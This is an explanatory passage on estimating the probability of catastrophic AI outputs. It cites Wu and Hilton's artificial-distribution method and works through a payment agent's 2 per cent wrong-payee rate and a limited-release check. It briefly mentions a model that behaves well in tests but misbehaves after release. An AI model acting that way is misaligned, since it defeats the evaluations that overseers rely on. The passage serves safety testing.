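Wu and Hilton suggest a calculation that could cover contexts missing from the sample. Testers could define an artificial distribution broad enough to give every possible input some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output under it. This might reveal a model that behaves well in tests but would misbehave after release. However, the estimate would apply only to the artificial distribution, and the rate in real use could be much higher or lower.

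Scenario tests can still estimate one part of the harm formula, the probability of failure in a given situation. Suppose a developer is about to let its agent make payments. Testers build 500 realistic tasks in which two people have similar names, and the agent pays the wrong person in ten of them, a failure rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, the agent would send about 20 wrong payments per million uses if such tasks make up 1 in 1,000 uses, and about 0.2 if they make up 1 in 100,000.

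The developer can use a limited release to find out which is closer. If 30 of the first 30,000 uses involve similar names, the true share is probably between 0.7 and 1.4 per 1,000. The developer can then sample those uses more heavily and check whether real customers see the same 2 per cent.
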